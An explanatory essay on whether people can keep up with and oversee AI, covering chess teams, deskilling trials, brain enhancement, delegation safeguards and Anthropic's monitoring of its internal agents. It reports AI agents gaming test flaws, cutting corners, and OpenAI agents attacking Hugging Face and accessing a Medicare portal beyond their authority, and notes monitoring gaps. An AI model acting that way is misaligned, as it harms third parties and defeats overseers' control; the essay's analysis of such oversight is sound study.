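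People are also poor judges of whether working with AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by 19 per cent. The trial used tools from early 2025 and the slowdown may well have disappeared since, but developers who misjudge their own speed that badly may not notice when they have stopped adding anything to the AI's work.

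### How long the chess teams stayed ahead

Chess is the best-known case of people with computers beating computers alone, and the only one old enough to show what happens as the computers improve. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov with both men allowed to consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The computer-assisted match ended 3–3, because Topalov could use the computer to avoid the tactical mistakes that Kasparov would normally have punished.

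In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who had computers of their own. Garry Kasparov attributed this to the amateurs' skill in managing the machines, and many writers on AI have since used the result to argue that people and machines together beat either alone.

The amateurs' advantage depended on engines having weaknesses that people could recognise. The chess programs of 2005 calculated very well but misjudged some long-term plans and blocked positions, and they often disagreed with one another. A person who knew this could tell when to look deeper and which program to trust. As engines improved, this knowledge helped in fewer positions. By the late 2010s, strong players generally thought that overruling a top engine in a normal game did more harm than good.

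Chess tournaments for teams of people and engines have mostly died out, so there is little direct evidence about how such teams perform with today's engines. The closest evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and are allowed to use engines. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws. This may mean that the people contribute nothing, or that both sides play so close to perfectly that a human contribution can't change the result.

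In chess, teams of people and computers stayed ahead of computers alone for perhaps ten or fifteen years after a computer first beat the world champion. If other fields followed the same timetable, people working with AI could still outperform AI alone in 2035, even in fields where AI passes the best unaided expert before 2030. But one board game is poor evidence for a timetable. Real jobs also differ from chess, where all the relevant information is on the board, because a worker may know relevant things that the AI doesn't.

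### What using AI does to unaided skill

People correct more of an AI's errors when they can do the work well themselves, so it matters whether using AI weakens that ability. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. They compared examinations that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

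The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, that the two groups differed, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall harder to attribute to differences between the patients. But the average number of adenomas found per examination didn't fall by a statistically reliable amount.

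*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since looked for one in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, and not found it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors did better while using AI, but showed no clear gain or loss after they stopped, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

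The Norwegian study included so few doctors that its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors to a rise of two. A loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but the results don't rule out a smaller one. A commentary on a third study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents that study as reassuring too. For now, the Polish result is little more than a reason to keep measuring.

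### Learning with AI

People who are still learning have more to lose from relying on AI, and the evidence about them comes from randomised trials. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues split nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students into three groups for maths practice, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, one used a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and one had only the usual materials. The first group did 48 per cent better than the third during practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam, which they took without the chatbot. The version with hints removed most of that loss.

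Using AI for just minutes can make adults perform worse once it is taken away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems, half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then removed the AI without warning. In the larger of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, while the others solved 77 per cent. The 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some of the drop may reflect lost interest rather than lost skill.

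Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, come closest to testing the abilities a reviewer needs. They had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI, and then tested how well they understood, read and debugged code. The AI group scored 17 points lower, which Anthropic, where the trial took place, equates to nearly two letter grades. Using AI didn't save them a significant amount of time. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers who used the AI to ask about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40 per cent.

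One careful trial found that students learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. Across 14 other studies they reviewed, AI also raised unaided test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations.

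The trials conflict less than their headlines do. In all of them, people who used AI to understand something retained more than people who used it to get something done. Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things, and they spent the time they saved on reading. Only 9 per cent, probably fewer than ten people, had it do the work for them. Their essays were better, but that advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without AI.

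That pattern doesn't prove that the way people use AI causes the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates trials that randomly assign access to AI from trials that also randomly assign how people use it. In the first kind, people choose whether to ask for hints or answers, and those who ask for hints may just be keener to learn.

### Who reviews the work when the juniors are gone

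A senior lawyer notices a dangerous clause partly because she drafted hundreds of contracts as a junior, and someone more senior sent the bad ones back. Her firm hired her because it needed those contracts, which clients paid for, and her training was a by-product. Once AI drafts contracts for almost nothing, the firm has to pay for the training itself, and a rival can then hire the lawyer it trained.

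The damage takes a long time to show. Suppose a firm has 30 reviewers, each of whom trained for ten years and then reviews for thirty, so that one retires and one qualifies every year. If it stops hiring juniors in 2026, the people already in training keep the number at 30 until 2036. After that, it falls by one a year. If the firm notices and starts hiring again in 2036, the first new reviewer qualifies in 2046, when 20 are left.

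The decline could begin earlier if people already in training hand their work to AI. Their employer might not notice, because their output would look fine. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's performance with AI systematically overstated how well they later did without it. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, although weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

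A profession can choose to pay for its trainees' practice, as medicine does. Trainee surgeons operate more slowly than their supervisors would, and in the United States public money covers part of the cost of their residencies. Law firms and software companies have no such arrangement, and they have only recently had a reason to want one because of AI.

### Narayanan's remedies

Narayanan's advice comes from his own working habits. He uses the time AI saves him to spend about ten hours a week learning new subjects and trying new ways of working. If he isn't exhausted at the end of the day, he suspects he has handed over too much to AI. He tries not to use agents as black boxes that take a request and return a result. He also tries to master a task before using AI for it, because people who hand over tasks they're bad at lose what little skill they had and then depend on AI even more.

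These habits take a lot of time. Someone who spends ten hours of a 40-hour week learning has to be a third more productive in the other 30 to keep output the same. A professor can choose to work this way, but a junior employee with a quota usually can't, even though she needs the practice more.

No trial seems to have tested Narayanan's rules as he states them. The closest evidence comes from six experiments, collected by Contractor and Reyes, that steered a random selection of learners towards using an AI tool to learn instead of to get answers. In four, this raised later test scores. The gains were 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations in the three that used measures such as withholding answers, written guidance and compulsory note-taking, and 0.78 in the one that used a structured sequence of prompts. In one of the other two experiments, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor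 than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in their questions but didn't improve their exam results.

Mastering a task before using AI may also make a difference. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This result fits Narayanan's rule and counts against the hope that AI by itself will train the next generation of reviewers.

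All of this measures how well people do without AI. To find out whether the remedies keep people ahead of AI alone, researchers would have to train one group by Narayanan's rules and another in the usual way, give both the same AI system, and compare their results with the system's own. The trial would have to run for years, because that's how long it takes to train a reviewer, and by the end the AI system would be several generations out of date.

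## Whether human brains can be enhanced in time

Narayanan's remedies don't change the brain, but some people hope to enhance it with implants, drugs or genetic selection, or to run a working copy of one on a computer. To help humans keep pace with AI in the mid-2030s, a method would have to add a lot of ability and reach working adults by 2035. The methods available now add a few IQ points at most. Those that might add much more either don't exist yet or work only for people who haven't been born.

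### What brain implants can do in late 2026

A *brain-computer interface* connects the brain to a computer, usually through electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain. Nearly everyone who has one is paralysed. Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, and few people can understand his speech. In 2023 a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, implanted 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that coordinates speech. When he tries to talk, software turns the signals from the electrodes into words on a screen and reads them aloud in a copy of his old voice.

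Harrell has averaged 56 words a minute with his brain-computer interface over nearly two years of use at home, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026). In controlled tests the system got more than 99 per cent of words right. In everyday use, however, he rated 79 per cent of his sentences as right or mostly right and corrected another 13 per cent, as NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports.

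Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, claims a higher speed. In October it said that one participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent of words wrong, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). The participant did this in the first week of use, but Neuralink hasn't published a peer-reviewed paper or said what the test involved, as IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out.

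Other systems let paralysed people type by decoding their attempted finger movements. A participant in the academic BrainGate trial reached 22 words a minute, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Neuralink's participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute, according to the company's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The table's average for ordinary smartphone users comes from Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*.

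| Method | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | about 160 | |
| Fast typist | 120 | |
| Neuralink, attempted speech | 75 | 5.8% |
| UC Davis, attempted speech | 56 | under 1% in controlled tests |
| Neuralink, attempted typing | up to 40 | not given |
| Average smartphone user | 36 | 2 to 5% |
| BrainGate, attempted typing | 22 | 1.6% |

The fastest implant is about half as fast as ordinary talking. Speed has hardly changed since 2023, when two Californian teams decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute but got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. Implants have since become more accurate, which matters more than speed to someone who can't speak.

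Musk nevertheless wrote in October that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Current speech implants decode a person's attempt to talk, so they can't go much faster than talking. Going much faster would require reading thoughts before the person puts them into words, and nobody has shown that this works at useful speed. Musk has also been too optimistic about Neuralink before. In July 2024 he expected about a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, but the company had 21 participants in January 2026.

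By November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it start a *pivotal trial*, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device (Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). The company's separate speech trial is due to finish in October 2028, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*. Neuralink hopes to implant healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. Some healthy people may therefore have implants by 2035, but with today's device they would communicate more slowly than they could by dictating to a phone.

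All these implants read signals out of the brain. Sending information in is harder, although cochlear implants have done it for decades by stimulating the nerve that carries sound. Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, Blindsight, would stimulate the visual cortex with patterns from a camera. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026), Musk compares the first images to Atari graphics, and Neuralink had not reported implanting Blindsight in a person by November.

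OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded a rival company, Merge Labs, which aims to reach more neurons by using ultrasound instead of electrodes. It raised $252 million, some of it from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. A device that didn't need open-brain surgery would be much easier to offer to healthy people. But UNIAN reports that a commercial product may take years or even decades, so counting on one by 2035 would be optimistic.

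### Why a faster connection doesn't speed up thinking

Suppose an engineer takes two hours to review an AI-written report. She spends 30 minutes reading, 80 minutes working out whether it is right and 10 minutes typing her verdict. An implant that typed instantly would save her 10 minutes. If it also put the text into her head instantly, she would finish in 80 minutes, 1.5 times as fast as before. A better implant of this kind could not shorten the review further, because she would spend all 80 minutes thinking.

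Harrell's records suggest that speed limits a conversation less than one might expect. He produced nearly 2 million words in 3,800 hours of use, or about nine words a minute. At his average speed, producing those words would take only about a sixth of that time. Like anyone, he presumably spent much of the rest listening, reading and thinking.

If preparation takes up 85 per cent of a researcher's "thinking" time, as Licklider's diary suggests, removing all of it would make her almost seven times as productive. But computers already do most of the preparation he recorded, without being connected to anyone's brain.

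Putting text into the brain is also different from putting in knowledge. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky point out that a screen already delivers information to the brain quickly, in a form it can process. To improve on reading, an implant would have to connect new facts to what the person already believes and can do, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores beliefs or skills.

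Some implants act directly on a mental ability. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues at Wake Forest recorded activity in the memory centres of epilepsy patients when the patients remembered something correctly, then stimulated the same region with patterns based on those recordings. The stimulation improved performance on memory tests by about a third. The patients already had electrodes for medical reasons and many had poor memories, so the result may not carry over to a healthy scientist. Better memory would help her review a long proof or contract, but it wouldn't make her reason faster.

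### What embryo selection could add

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), clinics often create several embryos and transfer one. Parents can pay a company to read each embryo's DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up many small genetic effects to predict a trait. Ehud Karavani and colleagues worked out how much this could achieve in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents is:

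expected gain = (expected best of n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

*R²* is the share of the variation in test scores that the polygenic score predicts. The formula halves it because siblings' polygenic scores have only about half the variance of unrelated people's. The "expected best of n" is how far the highest of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. With an R² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.224, or about 5 IQ points.

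| Number of embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.4 points | 11.9 points |

Each extra embryo to choose from adds less to the expected gain in IQ. With a genetic predictor that explains 10% of the variance in IQ (an R² of 0.10), choosing from 100 embryos instead of ten adds only about three points, and few couples get even ten usable embryos from one round of IVF.

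Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain at about 2.5 points using the scores available in 2019. That year, Andrea Allegrini and colleagues combined several scores to predict up to 11 per cent of the variation in intelligence among British adolescents (an R² of 0.11), one of the best peer-reviewed results. Companies claim more. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was promising more than six points from ten embryos, which implies an R² of about 0.14. Another company, Herasight, has since claimed a score that would raise R² to between 0.15 and 0.2.

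The formula probably overstates the gain, because polygenic scores partly capture the effects of the family a child grows up in. Parents with more education, for example, may pass on their genes and also keep more books at home, but all of a couple's embryos would grow up with the same books. Saskia Selzam and colleagues found in 2019 that scores for cognitive traits predicted differences between families about 60 per cent more strongly than differences between siblings. Allowing for that would cut the 5 points to about 3. The scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data comes from Europeans.

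Even with a far better score, one that predicted half of all variation in IQ, choosing from ten embryos would add only 11.5 points. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom reached the same figure in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They also considered repeating the selection over many generations in the laboratory, by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos. They estimated that ten rounds might add as much as 130 points, although they expected diminishing returns. Nobody has reported a healthy human birth from eggs or sperm made this way, and the estimate is little more than a guess because it is so far outside the normal range of human intelligence.

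Genetic enhancement before birth would come too late for the mid-2030s, since a child born in 2027 will be eight in 2035 and won't be an experienced researcher until about 2055. Editing adults' genes would avoid this wait, but a commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that genes affect ability largely through early brain development, which adults have already completed.

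### Stimulants and brain emulation

Drugs are the only enhancement that adults can already use. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined experiments on healthy adults and found that methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil by 0.12. On an IQ scale, these gains would be about three and two points, though most experiments tested narrower abilities such as memory and attention. D-amphetamine had no reliable overall effect.

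Small gains on simple tests may disappear in complicated work. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people a problem in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. On methylphenidate, modafinil or dextroamphetamine, they worked longer and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but the sets they chose were worth less. In an earlier experiment with tournament chess players, stimulants made players think longer about their moves and lose more games on time. They seemed to play better in the games they finished. This is some evidence of a benefit when there is no hurry, but people usually have to review AI work quickly.

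*Whole brain emulation* would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. It is the only one of these methods that could remove the brain's speed limit, because the copy could run faster on better hardware. People could also make more copies. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Researchers would have to preserve and scan a brain, trace its wiring from the images, work out how each part behaves and simulate the whole brain.

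In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, or about 600,000 times as many. Emulating a brain also takes more than a wiring map, which leaves out much of how each neuron responds to signals and how connections change with experience. Biologists have had the wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't fully reproduce the worm's behaviour from it. Emulating a human brain by 2035 looks extremely unlikely unless advanced AI does most of the research, in which case people would already have fallen behind.

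Partial success could make the problem worse. The same commenter on *We have to Upgrade* notes that AI researchers might copy useful algorithms from the brain before anyone could emulate a whole person. Soares and Yudkowsky have a similar worry about research into how the brain stores beliefs.

### Cyborg horses and the case for upgrading first

Soares and Yudkowsky compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. They accept that a horse with enough machinery inside it could in principle keep up with a racing car, but argue that nobody could have built one by the time the car arrived, even by starting twenty years early. They expect AI to stay ahead of enhanced people in the same way. If an enhanced person could control ten computers by thought, they write, an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

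The horse comparison illustrates their claim but doesn't prove it, because it isn't evidence of how hard brains are to improve. The speed at which each technology develops is better evidence. AI companies can change a model, test it and release a better one within months. Neuralink has had to wait for surgery, healing and regulators, and about 30 people have received its implants in nearly three years. In roughly the same period, METR's time horizon for the best AI systems went from minutes to at least 16 hours. The two can't be measured on a common scale, but no form of enhancement has shown anything like that growth.

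The comparison is weaker for supervision, because an enhanced reviewer could be far behind an AI system and still catch more of its mistakes than an ordinary reviewer would. How much a few IQ points would help is unknown, but the trials of human judges give little reason to expect a large effect, since many of the judges' errors came from trusting an answer they had already seen.

*We have to Upgrade* argues the opposite. It claims that human-level AI is inevitable, that unenhanced people will lose control of it, and that any success in making it share human values won't last. Even if that success did last, the post argues, bad people would have much more powerful tools. It concludes that the outcome can be good only if people become superintelligent too, and recommends work on brain-computer interfaces. Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge* similarly called merging with machines probably the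 best case for humanity.

By the post's own estimates, the upgrade would come too late. The author estimated, with very large uncertainty, that upgrading people would take about 15 years and that people would keep control for about six. Counting from 2023, control would end around 2029 and the upgrade would arrive around 2038. The author acknowledges this problem and hopes to speed up the upgrade and prolong human control.

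Commenters thought even 15 years was too optimistic. One put the probability at "essentially zero", because adapting and testing a method for people would take about that long even if it already worked in chimpanzees. Another had left a doctorate in neuroscience partly because of the obstacles to research on improving healthy people. He had come to expect substantial enhancement in 50 to 75 years, and thought extra effort would do more to delay the loss of control than to speed up enhancement. These are forum users' guesses, but the slow progress of implants since 2023 fits them better than it fits the post.

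Even after a merger, the machine part would soon do nearly all of the thinking if it kept improving and the brain didn't. One commenter expects a combined system to keep up with AI for only weeks or months before it becomes basically an AI system itself. The person would then have delegated the work, even though the computer was inside her skull. An upgrade also wouldn't necessarily make anyone wiser, so the concern raised in the post about powerful tools in bad hands would apply to upgraded people too.

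### Smarter people and the alignment problem

Soares and Yudkowsky support enhancement for a different purpose. They want smarter people to solve the *alignment problem*, which is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue what people want. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only seems right, much as alchemists couldn't tell whether they knew how to make gold. Researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves. They would still have ordinary human emotions and motives, which would make them easier to trust than an AI system of similar ability.

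The weak point is the link between intelligence and self-knowledge. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested it in 2012 by asking students how prone they were to common reasoning errors compared with others. Most thought they were less prone than average, and those with higher cognitive ability were, if anything, slightly more likely to think so. The students were far from von Neumann's level, so the result doesn't refute Soares and Yudkowsky, but it means that a plan for enhancement would have to measure whether people's judgment of their own ideas improved, not just their test scores.

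Small average gains could still produce many more exceptional people. Suppose parents of average ability have 100,000 children a year using embryo selection, and it raises the children's average IQ by 5 points without changing the spread. The number with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 135 to about 380. That would add many potential researchers, but nearly all would be within the range of ability that people already reach. Producing people more capable than Einstein would take a method such as repeated selection in the laboratory, which may never work.

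Soares and Yudkowsky say it is very uncertain whether the plan would succeed, and that it can't be carried out during a race to build superintelligence. Because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades, Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to halt AI development first. If those researchers came from embryos selected in 2026, the halt would have to last until about 2050 before most of them could begin work.

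## Delegating to AI without losing authority over it

People who can't match an AI system can still employ it, much as a homeowner employs an estate agent who knows the market better than she does. The agent's interests differ somewhat from hers, and she can't see everything he does or knows, so he can put his own interests first without her noticing. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, the *principal* being the person who hires the *agent*.

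In a 2008 study, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared homes that American estate agents sold for clients with homes the agents owned. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. An agent who keeps 1.5 per cent of the price earns only $150 by holding out for another $10,000, so he has little reason to tell a client to wait. A client who loses 3.7 per cent this way may still do better than she would by selling the house herself.

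Experts also behave because they have a lot to lose. In the simplest model of deterrence, an agent stays honest if:

chance of discovery × loss on discovery > gain from cheating

Suppose a surgeon could make $20,000 a year from unnecessary operations, but would lose $2 million in future earnings if the hospital found out. She has reason to stay honest as long as the yearly chance of discovery is above 1 per cent. A hospital board can probably make discovery that likely even if it understands very little surgery.

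An AI agent has no salary or licence to lose. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, but nobody knows whether that threat deters it the way the threat of losing a career deters a surgeon. If it doesn't, the person delegating has to either use an agent that gains nothing from cheating or catch nearly all the cheating themselves.

Current AI systems may have little to gain from working against their users' interests. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, describes their failures as "bounded misalignment": a model may cut corners or break rules to finish a task, but it doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If that's right, an AI agent is in one respect easier to employ than an estate agent, whose interests can differ from the client's. The author accepts that scheming could still emerge in more capable models.

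### Whether the usual safeguards work on an AI agent

Ministers, shareholders and patients direct experts in much the same ways. They look at results, consult rival experts, sue, fire people, and insist on a delay before anything irreversible happens.

Judging experts by their results takes the least knowledge, but they can improve the measured results without improving their work. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals had responded partly by avoiding very ill patients, whose health suffered. AI agents have likewise exploited flaws in the tests that developers use to score them. A company can safely judge an AI system that routes parcels by how many arrive on time, since customers will complain about the rest. This method doesn't work for a system that plans pension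 investments for 2050, because the results will come decades too late.

AI makes second opinions almost free, though two models that share blind spots are less useful than two independent experts. A principal can also test an AI adviser by giving it the same case a hundred times, changing only whether the best option benefits the adviser's developer, and seeing whether the advice changes. This wouldn't work on a senior civil servant, who would remember the first version. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* describes a similar advantage of AI monitors. An inspector could let one read classified files and then erase its memory, and officials couldn't hide wrongdoing from it among a huge number of documents.

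Nobody can fine or imprison an AI system, so liability has to fall on the company that makes or uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misinformed about fares by its website chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Liability works less well for very large harms. Suppose a company with assets of $50 million runs an AI agent that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50,000. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard is worth five times its cost. Requiring insurance, as many countries do for nuclear plants, would help because it gives the insurer a reason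 to inspect.

Switching off an AI agent can take seconds, whereas dismissing a senior official may take months. The difficulty is what happens next. A hospital can suspend a surgeon because other surgeons can take her patients. If an insurer has let its claims handlers go and AI agents process 40,000 claims a week, switching them off means that nobody gets paid. The insurer could find out whether it still has a real power of dismissal by running without the agents for a few days a year, as hospitals test their backup generators. If its managers don't dare run the test, they have probably lost that power. (All this assumes that the agents don't interfere with the switch.)

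Delay gives a principal time to use the other safeguards. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, faster than the staff could work out what was wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a hypothetical Cuban missile crisis that runs ten times as fast and lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

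A person who delegates to an AI agent can make it wait as long as she likes before acting, but she loses the benefit of its speed. The delay is also useless unless someone competent examines the action before it takes effect.

### How much Anthropic has delegated

AI companies are probably the most advanced case of this kind of delegation, because they use AI agents to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September, the company published an index measuring that share.

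The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, as *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) also reports.

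Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so the models were in effect assessing their own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The ratings could be too high or too low, but people could check them with fairly little effort. Rating 400 randomly chosen tasks by hand would estimate the true share to within about four percentage points.

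About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance, usually within seconds, and blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reads the agents' records afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automatic review and passes about 50 cases to people. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, so people see between one in a million and one in two million transcripts this way.

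People could review far more than 50 cases a week. At four minutes each, eight or nine full-time reviewers could get through all 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. But people could not feasibly review the billion decisions the monitor allowed, so Anthropic's authority over its agents depends mainly on how well automatic systems select what to block and what to show people.

As of October, people still controlled the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' account of METR's investigation. METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Developers have badly misjudged their own speed before, so the increase in these estimates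 is probably more informative than the estimates themselves.

The public is also a kind of principal, and it depends on Anthropic for nearly all its information. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing more would have made the risks worse.

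Even under these terms, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible, as Anthropic had not, that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The outside reviewers still agree with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### How late OpenAI noticed two incidents

An incident in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how long a developer can take to notice that its agents have exceeded their authority. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and nine days after the attack began. An independent investigation appeared on 26 August, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

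In the other incident, agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least 44 days later. At the pace of Anthropic's agents that month, agents could make about 1.4 billion decisions in 44 days and 290 million in nine.

Two cases from one company can't establish a typical delay. They also leave out incidents nobody has noticed yet, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. But OpenAI has had good reason to watch its agents more closely since the summer, and it paused some training.

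These delays matter most when the damage becomes permanent before anyone notices. A bank may be able to recover a mistaken payment after nine days, but a hospital can't take back a drug that a patient has taken. A principal who expects to notice problems after about nine days should let an agent act alone only where she could still repair the damage by then. A one-week delay before irreversible acts would have ended before OpenAI identified its agents' part in either incident. A longer delay might not have helped either, since agents that exceed their authority may not submit their actions for approval.

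### How people could lose influence without any safeguard failing

In the cases so far, each principal has had her own agent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when companies, governments and individuals all delegate at once. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work and cooperation. That need limits how badly institutions can treat people, even when nobody is voting or protesting.

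In the United States, roughly 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Companies make what people want largely because people earn wages and spend them. If AI does the work, people without other income will have less to spend and less influence over what companies make. Governments would also collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they would have less reason to educate people or keep them content.

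Officials and soldiers are another check, because they can refuse orders. Suppose a government tells 200 tax inspectors to harass its opponents, and each inspector has only a 1 per cent chance of refusing publicly or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. But 200 copies of one AI model will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that at least one does either could be close to 1 per cent. A model that always refused such orders would protect people better than the inspectors do, but the government may be the one choosing the model.

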